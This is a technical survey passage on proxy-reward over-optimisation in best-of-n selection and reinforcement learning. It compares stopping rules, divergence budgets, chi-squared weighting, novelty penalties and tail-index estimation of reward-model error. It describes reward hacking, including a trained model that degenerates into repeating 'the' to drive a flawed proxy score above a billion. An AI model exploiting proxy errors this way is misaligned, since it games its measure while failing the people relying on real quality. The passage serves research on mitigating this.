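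Theorem 5 gives little help with choosing M here. The proxy in the running example misorders about a quarter of random pairs, so Mε reaches 1 at M = 4. No win rate can fall short by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative from M = 4 onward, although the best cap is about 45. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible pattern of errors, including patterns much worse than this one.

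### Stopping before any plausible reward could fall

A developer who trains a model on a proxy can also fix the limit in advance by making an assumption about how far the proxy is from the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) express that distance as an angle in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

If a model acts in a world with a finite number of situations and actions, we can describe its behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps for less. These frequencies define a point in a high-dimensional space, and the model's expected reward is the dot product of that point with the list of rewards. Each reward function therefore gives a direction in the space. The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, after we remove the part of each that adds the same amount to expected reward however the model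 behaves. If the angle is zero, they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

The points for all possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and after one of these turns the true reward may start to fall.

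The stopping rule follows from adding two angles. Suppose the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, and the next training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy and makes an angle φ + θ with the step. It falls if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is L cos φ, where L is the length of the proxy's reward list after the same discarding, so the developer should stop as soon as

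proxy gain per unit of distance < L sin θ.

The rule stops training when the proxy's rate of improvement falls below half its maximum for θ = 30 degrees, or below about 17% of its maximum for θ = 10 degrees. If the rate only decreases during training, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

A developer who isn't tied to one training path can improve the worst case further. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, its lowest possible value is proportional to the distance in the proxy's direction minus tan θ times the distance at right angles to it. Karwowski and colleagues show that training can maximise this quantity directly.

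The stopping rule was tested in small simulated environments, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. Ordinary training made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With the stopping rule, the true reward did not fall in any of them.

The rule also lost a lot of true reward, between 10% and 44% on average depending on the type and size of the environment, though it lost less when the angle was small. It stops as soon as a single reward function within the angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In about four cases out of five, the true reward would not have fallen under ordinary training, so stopping early prevented no decline. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a decline is essential.

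The stopping rule depends on an estimate of the angle θ. If the estimate is too large, the rule gives up some reward but keeps the guarantee. If it is too small, the decline can be as bad in the worst case as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues knew θ because they constructed both rewards in each case. For other settings, they suggest estimating it from the amount of data behind the proxy, or from expensive direct evaluations of the true reward. The second option requires the gold measure again, although a developer could take those measurements before training begins.

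### A budget set by the amount of data

A proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons should withstand harder selection than one trained on 600. Aouad and colleagues work out how the limit on selection should grow with the amount of data.

In their model, possible responses have independent, normally distributed true values with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The proxy's training data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses (M is no longer the cap used above), chosen without knowing which responses are good or which prompt will come up. The chooser may move at most K nats of KL divergence away from a reference model that picks without regard to value. The gain in expected true value is then at most

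σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

One half of this bound comes from the divergence. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Take f = t(V − μ) for some positive t. Under the reference model V is normal, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2, and

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

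The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The chooser has learned nothing about any other response, so its expected value is still μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest V − μ among compared responses that are relevant to the prompt, or zero if none is positive. An exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, and on average at most 2pM responses qualify, so

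average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives the same expression as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a chooser can come close to this upper bound by comparing every pair within a fixed set of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole set, and then selecting by that ranking. For a fixed p and large budgets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The gain grows at the same rate when comparisons are noisy, so that the worse response sometimes wins.

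They advise setting the budget K to about log(pM), because a smaller one leaves information in the data unused and a larger one has no more information to use. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The ceiling rises slowly with the number of comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

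They also warn that a larger budget risks over-optimising the proxy, but their model doesn't produce that result. The proxy in their proofs is the posterior mean of each response's true value given the comparisons, so harder selection does no harm, as with correct shrinkage. The gain levels off beyond K of about log(pM) but never declines. A real reward model is not a posterior mean, and the true value may start to fall well before K reaches that level. In the running example, the half of the bound that depends on K allows a gain of about 2.5 at n = 64 and about 3.4 at n = 1,024, while the true value under best-of-n falls from about 1.33 to about 0.24.

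Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain grows with data. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare them in pairs, producing up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest average gold score across the values of N they tried.

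The peaks closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest proxy with noiseless comparisons, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish between the two fits, because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over this range and there were only ten trained proxies. For the two larger proxies with noiseless comparisons, the tests favoured √(log M).

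The fit was looser when the labels were noisy. With about a third of the labels differing from the gold model's ordering, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, and plain log M fit slightly better for the smaller one. Both of the steeper curves fit badly, which is good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but the exact formula is less certain.

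Aouad and colleagues chose N for each proxy by looking at the gold scores, so they stopped at a measured peak. Their fits therefore don't show whether a budget of K = log(pM), set in advance from M alone, would have landed near that peak.

Calculating such a budget also requires p, which nobody has measured. Taken literally, p was zero in the experiment, because none of the training answers were candidates for the test prompts. The bound would then allow no gain. The proxies did well because they had learned something general about good answers, and the model leaves this out by treating all true values as independent. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over to new prompts. With 300,000 comparisons and K set to log(1 + 2pM), a p of 1 gives about 13.3 nats, or about 1.6 million candidates under best-of-n. A p of 1 in 1,000 gives about 1,600 candidates,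 and 1 in 100,000 gives about 18.

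## The case for marking down unreliable candidates

A cap on selection treats all candidates in the top share alike, even those with unreliable scores. Someone who can identify those candidates can mark them down and keep selecting hard among the rest. In the running example, discarding every badly measured candidate would prevent the reversal, and the best of 1,024 would be worth about 2.3. Shrinkage based on the score alone can reach only about 1.90. Catching nine in ten of the badly measured candidates would still move the turning point from about 50 candidates to several hundred and raise the peak from about 1.33 to about 1.8.

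### Penalties for uncertainty

The simplest way to mark candidates down is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

penalised score = score − k × standard error.

The standard error is the typical size of the error in that candidate's score, and the chooser sets k. The penalty subtracts the same amount however high the score is, whereas shrinkage subtracts a fraction of the score's distance from the prior mean.

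Subtracting k standard errors from each score can pick a different candidate than shrinkage does. Suppose an ordinary candidate in the running example scores 3 with a standard error of 1, and a badly measured one scores 15 with a standard error of 10. With k = 1, the penalised scores are 2 and 5, so the badly measured candidate wins. The posterior means are 1.5 and about 0.15, so shrinkage picks the ordinary candidate.

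A penalty with any k above 4/3 would reverse the choice here, but no fixed k works for every pool size. With k = 2, a pool of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of containing a badly measured candidate that still beats every ordinary one. If errors are normal, k has to grow roughly as √(2 log n) to match the largest of n errors, which gives about 3.7 for 1,024 candidates.

The advantage of a penalty is that it can guarantee a limit on the chooser's loss without a prior. Suppose the penalties are large enough that no candidate's penalised score exceeds its true value. Let B be the truly best candidate and W the one with the highest penalised score. W is worth at least its penalised score, which is at least as high as B's. The chooser therefore loses at most the gap between B's true value and B's penalised score, which equals B's penalty minus B's error. Other unreliable candidates cannot raise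 this limit, however many there are or however extreme their scores.

Shrinkage gives a higher average true value than a penalty if the prior and noise model are right. A penalty suits someone who has no credible prior, or who minds overestimating a candidate more than missing a good one.

### Linear weights instead of exponential ones

Often nobody knows the standard error of each score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start instead from the proxy's mean squared error over the reference model's outputs, ε², which is easier to estimate. This average doesn't show which outputs have large errors, so their rule has to work wherever those errors lie.

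Let w be the factor by which a selection rule multiplies an output's probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average size of error after selection ≤ √(average of w² × ε²),

where the average of w² is over the reference model's outputs. A rule can therefore limit the error it picks up by keeping that average low. Without selection it equals 1. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared divergence as half the amount by which it exceeds 1.

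Their rule maximises the expected score minus β times this divergence. Raising w slightly for some output gains its score and costs βw, so at the optimum the difference between the two must be the same for every output the rule keeps. This gives

w = (score − cutoff)/β above the cutoff, and 0 below it,

with the cutoff set so that w averages 1. With a KL penalty, the cost is β log w (plus a constant) instead of βw, which makes w proportional to exp(score/β), the weighting that soft best-of-n approaches. *Best-of-Tails* moves between the linear and exponential forms according to the tail of the scores.

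The difference is greatest for rare, extreme scores. Suppose β is 1 and nearly all outputs score 0, but one in a million gets a score of 20 because of an error. With exponential weights, that output makes up about 99.8% of what the rule returns. Linear weights multiply its probability by about 21, so the rule returns it about once in 48,000 draws.

To apply the linear weights, Huang and colleagues draw N candidates and find the cutoff that makes the weights average 1 in that pool. They then go through the candidates in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If scores run from 0 to R, this takes about R/β candidates, times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from the exponential weights in the same way can take about exp(R/β) candidates. When R/β is 10, that is about 22,000 candidates instead of about 10.

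### What the mean squared error guarantees

The guarantee compares the rule with any target distribution over outputs. Let C be the target's average of w², which is small if the reference model already produces the target's outputs fairly often. If scores and true values both lie between 0 and R, the rule's expected true value falls short of the target's by at most a constant times

√C × ε + βC + ε²/β.

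Raising β increases the second term because the rule selects too weakly, and lowering it increases the third because the rule favors more candidates that the proxy overrates. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C × ε. Huang and colleagues also prove that no rule can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of that amount when C is at least 16.

Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. Its bound contains a term that grows like √n × ε, and in some cases the shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3) even with the best n. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Best-of-n does nearly as well when the target multiplies no output's probability by more than a modest factor, which is a stricter condition than a small average of w².

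The chi-squared rule's bound doesn't depend on the pool size N, so once the pool is large enough, drawing more candidates can't push performance below the bound. Performance that starts above the bound can still fall towards it. The best β depends on C and ε, which the chooser may not know.

Chi-squared divergence arises again when correlation measures the proxy's quality. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers systems that act over many steps, where w compares how often two policies take each action in each situation. Put the proxy and true reward on a scale with standard deviation 1 under the original policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²), uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the average of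 w² minus 1. Any larger gain in the proxy must be partly real:

r × true gain ≥ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²).

A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection when the proxy's scores have a heavy tail.

Neither bound is informative in the running example. The mean squared error is about 2, twice the variance of true value, and a blind draw already satisfies the bound based on it. With a very large pool and the chi-squared rule's best β (about 0.14), the correlation bound subtracts about 4.2 from a proxy gain of about 3.1, so it guarantees nothing. The rule itself still reaches a true value of about 1.08 in that setting, compared with about 1.33 for best-of-n at its peak and about 0.24 for best-of-1,024. A β about six times smaller would cut the true value to about 0.24, so β needs tuning as much as n does.

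Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared rule on maths and chemistry questions with right or wrong answers. They drew about 20,000 answers per question from small open models and scored them with four reward models. With the smallest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers from Mistral-7B lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 12% compared with picking an answer at random, while the chi-squared rule raised it by about 4%. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by about 64% and the chi-squared rule raised it by about 53%.

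These comparisons give the chi-squared rule an advantage, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. They explain that the ideal target for right-or-wrong questions is a random correct answer. This target multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, so the stricter condition for best-of-n adds no further requirement.

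### Expected value or win rate

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. They object to measuring success by expected true value and proxy quality by squared error. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, which show which answer is better but don't provide a natural unit for how much better. Doubling every score leaves best-of-n's choices unchanged but changes the squared error. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate and proxy quality by pairwise error (the share of random pairs that the proxy misorders).

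With these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, its shortfall in win rate has the same bound as the top-N/M rule's, with n in place of M and no 1/N term. Sriraman and Block prove that no rule can improve on this bound at its best n by more than a constant factor. They also prove that the chi-squared rule, even with its best β, can be worse than a random pick from the top share of scores by an arbitrarily large factor.

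One reason the chi-squared rule can do poorly in the running example is that its weights depend on the size of each score, so a wild score of 30 gets far more weight than an ordinary score of 3. Replacing every score with its percentile first keeps the candidates in the same order but raises the rule's best true value from about 1.08 to about 1.40, close to the roughly 1.42 from a random pick in the top 64th.

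The two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-n involve rare outputs that greatly change expected true value but hardly change the win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally. Suppose the values of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a harmful answer has a value of −100. A rule that returns the best ordinary answer 99% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time has a win rate of about 99%, but its expected value is about −0.01, compared with 0.5 for a random ordinary answer.

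The assumptions about the proxy also differ, and neither implies the other. A proxy that doubles every true value orders all pairs correctly but may have a large squared error, while one with tiny errors may put many nearly equal answers in the wrong order. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error alone does not guarantee a good expected true value.

Their analysis therefore suits a developer whose users compare answers side by side and whose proxy was trained on such comparisons. That developer can use best-of-n with a tuned n, or the top-N/M rule if the pool size may grow. Huang and colleagues' analysis suits someone who cares how large the gains and losses are and has a proxy in the same units as true value, such as a forecast of profit checked against actual results. For right-or-wrong answers, win rate and expected value are equivalent up to a constant factor, and both analyses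 favour a well-tuned best-of-n. The choice between the analyses matters most when rare failures are very harmful. A high win rate then gives little reassurance, and the mean squared error is useful only if it includes those failures.

### Ensembles of proxies

The chi-squared rule limits every large increase in probability, whether or not the proxy is wrong about the answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative and prefer to estimate the uncertainty of each answer's score. One established way is to train several reward models and mark down answers on which they disagree.

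Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles help against over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce it without eliminating it. Disagreement within an ensemble shows only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose half of each model's error variance is common to all members and half is independent. Averaging five models leaves 60% of the original variance, and the common half doesn't show up in their disagreement. For example, if all the models have learned to overrate length, they will all give a high score to a long, bad answer.

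Another obstacle is that good reward models are expensive to train. Yu and colleagues note that organisations typically have only one for each domain.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a single reward model, which they leave unchanged. They reverse a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning system for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Their method, "caution", penalises answers that are hard to predict:

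1. Take the numbers that an inner layer of the reward model produces for an answer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those numbers, using ordinary answers from the language model. This requires questions but no labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the ones used in training.
4. Put the reward score and this error on comparable scales, subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

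They tested it on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the predictor only on school maths problems (GSM8K), so the other two tests, harder maths (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard), show how well it transfers. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward score alone | Score with novelty penalty | Novelty penalty alone |
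|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the school problems, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about three points. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares the penalised rule's peak with the reward model's final accuracy. When both use 512 candidates, the improvement is about 13%, or 9.6 percentage points.

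The penalty helped less on the unfamiliar tests. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined rule still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, and ignoring the reward score altogether worked best. A chooser would need some gold measurements to discover that using the reward score was making the choices worse.

The penalty's effect depends on the predictor's training target and size. When the predictor learned to match the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal activations, the penalty never improved on the peak reached with the reward model alone. Larger predictors matched the activations more closely but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that these predictors had also become too good at predicting the activations for unusual answers.

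The weight on the penalty also matters. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, a weight of 0.8 (where 0 means the score alone and 1 means novelty alone) gave 81.0%, but a weight of 0.2 gave only 72.5%. The paper's list of settings gives 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with its main results.

Some of the improvement may come from detecting bad formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and did not give its final answer in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place, and the new top answer was correct and followed the format. A simple format check might have produced part of the same gain.

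Yu and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case in which candidates are normally distributed and the true reward depends on only some of their features. The proxy weighs those features correctly but also responds to irrelevant ones. Best-of-n then loses a constant share of the best attainable true value, about 29% if the irrelevant features add as much variance as the relevant ones. With a suitable penalty on the irrelevant features, the share lost goes to zero as the pool grows. True value never falls under best-of-n in this model, because everything is normal. The theorem therefore shows that a penalty can make selection more efficient, but not that it prevents such a fall.

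The proof also assumes that the best candidate is no more unusual than the others. In practice, an excellent answer may be unlike anything the predictor has seen, and the penalty would then count against it. The penalty can also miss errors, because the badly measured candidates in the running example need not look unusual except in their scores. Unfamiliarity indicates error only to the extent that the proxy's errors fall on unfamiliar candidates. A chooser can check this by taking gold measurements of both familiar and unfamiliar candidates.

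## Whether the tail of the error can be estimated

Gold measurements can show where a proxy goes wrong, but the errors that do the most harm under strong selection are also the rarest, so any sample contains few of them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a chooser needs only one number, which describes how quickly extreme values become rare, and can estimate it from a few dozen scores. Others have found that such estimates often reflect noise or the units of the score.

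### The Hill estimator

Suppose the chance of an error above x falls like x^(−1/κ) once x passes some threshold. The number κ is the tail index, and a larger κ means a heavier tail. For example, if the chance falls like 1/x³, κ is 1/3.

For errors beyond the threshold, the logarithm of error divided by threshold then has an exponential distribution with mean κ. The Hill estimator, which dates from 1975, averages these logarithms over the K largest errors and uses the next largest as the threshold:

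estimate of κ = (1/K) × Σ log(i-th largest error/(K+1)-th largest error), summed over i from 1 to K.

If the four largest errors are 16, 8, 6 and 4, and K is 3, the estimate is the average of log 4, log 2 and log 1.5, or about 0.83.

An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so the estimate has a standard error of about κ/√K. That is 38% of κ with 7 values and 18% with 32. A larger K reduces this noise but biases the estimate by including ordinary errors that don't follow the power law.

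The estimate is positive even when the tail is light, so a positive value alone is not evidence of a heavy tail. With 1,000 standard normal errors and K = 32, it averages about 0.18. The error in the running example, with its badly measured 1%, is also light-tailed, but the estimate there averages about 0.33, which would suggest a power law close to 1/x³. The top 32 of a million errors would give only about 0.10. But best-of-n with a few hundred candidates depends on the same range of errors as the sample of 1,000, so the higher estimate is the more useful warning. Getting it would take 1,000 gold measurements, and it would still vary by about 0.09 from one sample to the next.

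A chooser may need more precision than that. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues described earlier, an error with a tail index of about 0.17 caused a decline within 512 candidates, and one with an index of about 0.03 did not. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives a formula for the sample needed to tell two tails apart with a related estimator. For a standard significance test with an 80% chance of success, each sample needs about

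15.7 × (1 + average index)²/(difference in index)²

values beyond the threshold. Telling 0.17 from 0.03 takes about 1,070. If the threshold admits the top 5%, that means over 21,000 gold-labelled candidates for each proxy.

Zhou also gives an example of how a small sample can mislead. He scored a language model's answers for toxicity, with and without noise added to the model's inputs. With 2,000 prompts per condition, which gave 100 tail values, the noise seemed to raise the tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and a goodness-of-fit test did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the two indices were 0.907 and 0.916.

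Knowing the error's tail index exactly wouldn't be enough to find the number of candidates at which true value peaks, because that also depends on how true value is distributed. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates and an error with 5 degrees of freedom. When true value was normally distributed, the selected candidate's true value peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. When true value also had a heavy tail, though lighter than the error's, the peak came much later, near the upper end of the range they tested.

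Another option is to assume the shape of the tail and fit only its position and width. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits a normal tail to the highest scores and uses it to predict how the best score grows with n. This needs much less data, but the prediction can be wrong if the tail has a different shape. In the running example, a normal curve fitted to ordinary candidates would predict a winning score of about 4.6 at 1,024 candidates, while the actual average is about 15.

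### What a clean sample rules out

A chooser might set aside the shape of the tail and check a random sample for gross errors. If 1% of candidates had gross errors, the chance of finding none in gold measurements of 300 candidates would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A sample of 300 with no gross errors is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. More generally, if a sample of m candidates has no gross errors, the upper limit on the rate p is about 3/m, because (1 − p)^m = 0.05 at that limit and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

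A 1% rate of gross errors matters under best-of-n, because a pool of 100 candidates would contain one on average. In the running example, only about 0.3% of candidates have scores that overstate their true value by more than 5 points. A random sample of 300 would include none of them about 40% of the time, yet best-of-n starts to do harm beyond about 50 candidates.

### Measured tails of reward models

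In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the tails of real reward models. They examined a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and also gave Starling 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model.

The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous: they had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over only part of the range of K and fluctuated elsewhere. Under a true power law, the estimate would settle down as K changes. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the scores were consistent with light tails. They gave more weight to the results on Llama's text because it is closer to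 what a reward model would score in use.

They then searched for high-scoring sequences by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The search found sequences that scored only about two or three points above Llama's average and that Llama would almost never write. Mixing the best one into 1% of Llama's output would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Accepting only Llama's top-scoring outputs, about one in 600,000, would produce the same divergence and should raise the average score far more. The search therefore found no sign of the exploits that a heavy tail would allow, which raise the average score greatly with little KL divergence. It could not rule them out, because there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

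Later studies cover newer reward models but measure slightly different things. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports on six reward models near the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often had the larger variance. If the scores are normally distributed, that combination produces a reversal even without a heavy tail. However, variance mostly reflects ordinary answers, so this is only indirect evidence about the extremes.

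Gui and colleagues checked directly whether the top-ranked answers were correct. In a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top were rare and all occurred in code generation. They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two maths collections and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy showed no statistically supported decline with any reward model that was given both question and answer. When one of the models, Tulu, was given the answers without the questions, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, then fell by about six percentage points by 256.

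These results are reassuring about best-of-n at the pool sizes tested. Best-of-n draws its candidates from the reference model, so a random sample from that model contains the same kind of errors as the candidates, and the only question is whether the sample is large enough.

When an optimiser changes the source of candidates, a random sample from the reference model can miss the errors it finds. Reinforcement learning, for example, moves a model towards whatever the proxy rewards, including answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. The best sequence from Kwa and colleagues' search had a probability of about one in 10^582 under Llama, so no random sample would have contained it. Its score was unremarkable, but a random sample would not have revealed the score even if it had been enormous.

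Kwa and colleagues built a proxy with a heavy-tailed error. They treated a reward model's score as the truth and added an artificial error based on how often an answer used the word "the". Midway through training on this proxy, the language model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score passed a billion. Ordinary answers sampled before training would have included little text like this.

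### Best-of-Tails

*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen, makes the most optimistic use of tail estimation, adjusting selection separately for every prompt without any gold labels. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and scale their proxy scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N, and apply the Hill estimator to their distances from the maximum. If r_i is the i-th highest score, the estimate of κ is the average of log[(1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_i)].
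3. Convert the estimate into a setting α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts.
4. Give each candidate with score r the weight [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where λ is a temperature.
5. Pick a candidate at random in proportion to the weights.

As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 they are linear, which makes selection much gentler. Suppose λ is 0.1 and two candidates score 0.98 and 0.5. The higher scorer's weight is about 122 times the other's with exponential weights and 1.8 times with linear weights. At the halfway setting, α = 1.5, it is about 2.8 times, much closer to the linear result. Because κ₀ is the median, about half of the prompts get a setting at least as gentle as α = 1.5.

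Hsu and colleagues argue that this method needs relatively little data because a tail index is easier to estimate than a full distribution. In their comparison, the error shrinks like N^(−2/5) for the full distribution and like K^(−1/2) for the index. But they set K to √N, so the index's error shrinks like N^(−1/4), which is slower. Their other argument, that the algorithm needs only a rough estimate, is stronger. With N = 50 candidates, K is 7 and the index's standard error is about 38%. If the true index equals κ₀, an error of that size moves α from 1.5 to about 1.38 or 1.58.

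They tested the algorithm with up to 1,024 candidates per prompt, drawn at random from larger pools. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), college maths and chemistry (from MMLU), competition maths (MATH), and open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), where a separate reward model served as the gold measure. For the maths and chemistry tasks, they combined three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion.

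With best-of-n and soft best-of-n, true reward typically rose at first and later fell. The linear rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. *Best-of-Tails* generally reached a higher peak than the linear rule and did not decline later. It beat every alternative in one MATH setting, but it only matched best-of-n in an MMLU setting and ended up near the linear rule in a GSM8K setting.

These results don't show that the tail estimate caused the improvement. The comparison rules used exponential or linear weights or picked the top score. None used a fixed setting between exponential and linear, which might have done as well as one that changed with each prompt. The linear rule may also have been weaker than it needed to be. In the version by Huang and colleagues, a cutoff removes low-scoring candidates. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and λ at 0.1, no candidate below about 0.55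 could win. The weights in *Best-of-Tails* have no such cutoff, and if the experiments used them as written, the linear rule would have favored good scores only slightly over middling ones.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hill estimate can be very noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates. They add that the formula for α is a heuristic, that K and κ₀ need validation, and that scores clustered in several groups can make the estimate misleading.

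### Score tails and error tails

More candidates would reduce the noise in the estimate, but *Best-of-Tails* estimates the tail of the proxy scores, while the theorems about heavy tails concern the proxy's errors. It also uses "heavy tail" to mean that many candidates score near the maximum, whereas a heavy-tailed error produces a few scores far above the rest. Its model assumes that the share of candidates within a distance u of the maximum score is u^(1/κ), so about 79% of candidates score within 0.1 of the maximum when κ = 10, but only one in 10 billion does when κ = 0.1.

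This can make the algorithm select harder when it should be more careful. Suppose one of 1,024 candidates scores 0.99 because of a gross error, the next 32 score between 0.30 and 0.35, and the rest score lower. The estimate of κ is about 0.17, compared with about 1 if the scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The algorithm therefore uses weights closer to exponential in the pool with the gross error, which makes the bad candidate more likely to win.

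Scores crowded near the top may still be a useful warning in some cases. A reward model might score every convincing answer near the maximum, whether it is right or wrong. But an easy question that most answers get right would produce the same crowding. For the index to work as intended, prompts with crowded scores must be those where high scores are least reliable. A developer could test this by sorting prompts by their estimated κ and checking, with gold labels, whether true value declines mainly on prompts with high estimates.

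The chooser can infer more about the error when scores have no upper limit. If true value and error are independent, a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error, because adding an independent quantity cannot remove a heavy tail. A heavy tail in the score could come from either true value or error, so the chooser can attribute it to error only if they already know that true value has the lighter tail.

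If true value and error are not independent, even a light-tailed score doesn't show that the error is light-tailed, because both could have heavy tails that cancel when added. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, and treat the light tails they measured as strong evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed error.

The Hill estimate also depends on where the score's zero is set. Adding 12 to each of the four errors in the earlier example lowers the estimate from about 0.83 to about 0.30. Errors have a natural zero if the proxy and the true value share the same units, but many reward models' scores have no natural zero.

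A more drastic change of scale can make a heavy tail look light. The toxicity scores in Zhou's study were probabilities, and their top 5% had estimated tail indices between 0.9 and 1.2 for four language models. After he converted the probabilities to log-odds, the top 1% had indices between about −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. Zhou attributes the first result to scores piling up near 1. But part of the difference is expected, because the log-odds of a small probability are close to its logarithm, and the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has an exponential tail. Best-of-n would pick the same candidate on either scale, so we can't tell from a score's tail index alone where best-of-n becomes harmful.

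On tasks with right or wrong answers, all wrong answers have the same true value, so their scores differ only because of error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. A curve that keeps getting steeper indicates a tail lighter than exponential, a straight line indicates an exponential tail, and a curve that flattens indicates a heavy tail. The method requires gold labels to identify the wrong answers, and its result applies to right answers only if their errors follow the same distribution.

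### Gold labels at the top of the ranking

A chooser can avoid most of these problems by taking gold measurements of the highest-scoring candidates. Gui and colleagues' statistic for this is the average true value of the top-scoring share minus the average for all candidates. A negative value means that the top-scoring candidates are worse on average than random picks. For the Tulu reward model, the figure for the top 1% of answers was +0.054 when the model was given the question and −0.031 when it was not. Unlike a tail index, the statistic doesn't change when someone rescales the scores.

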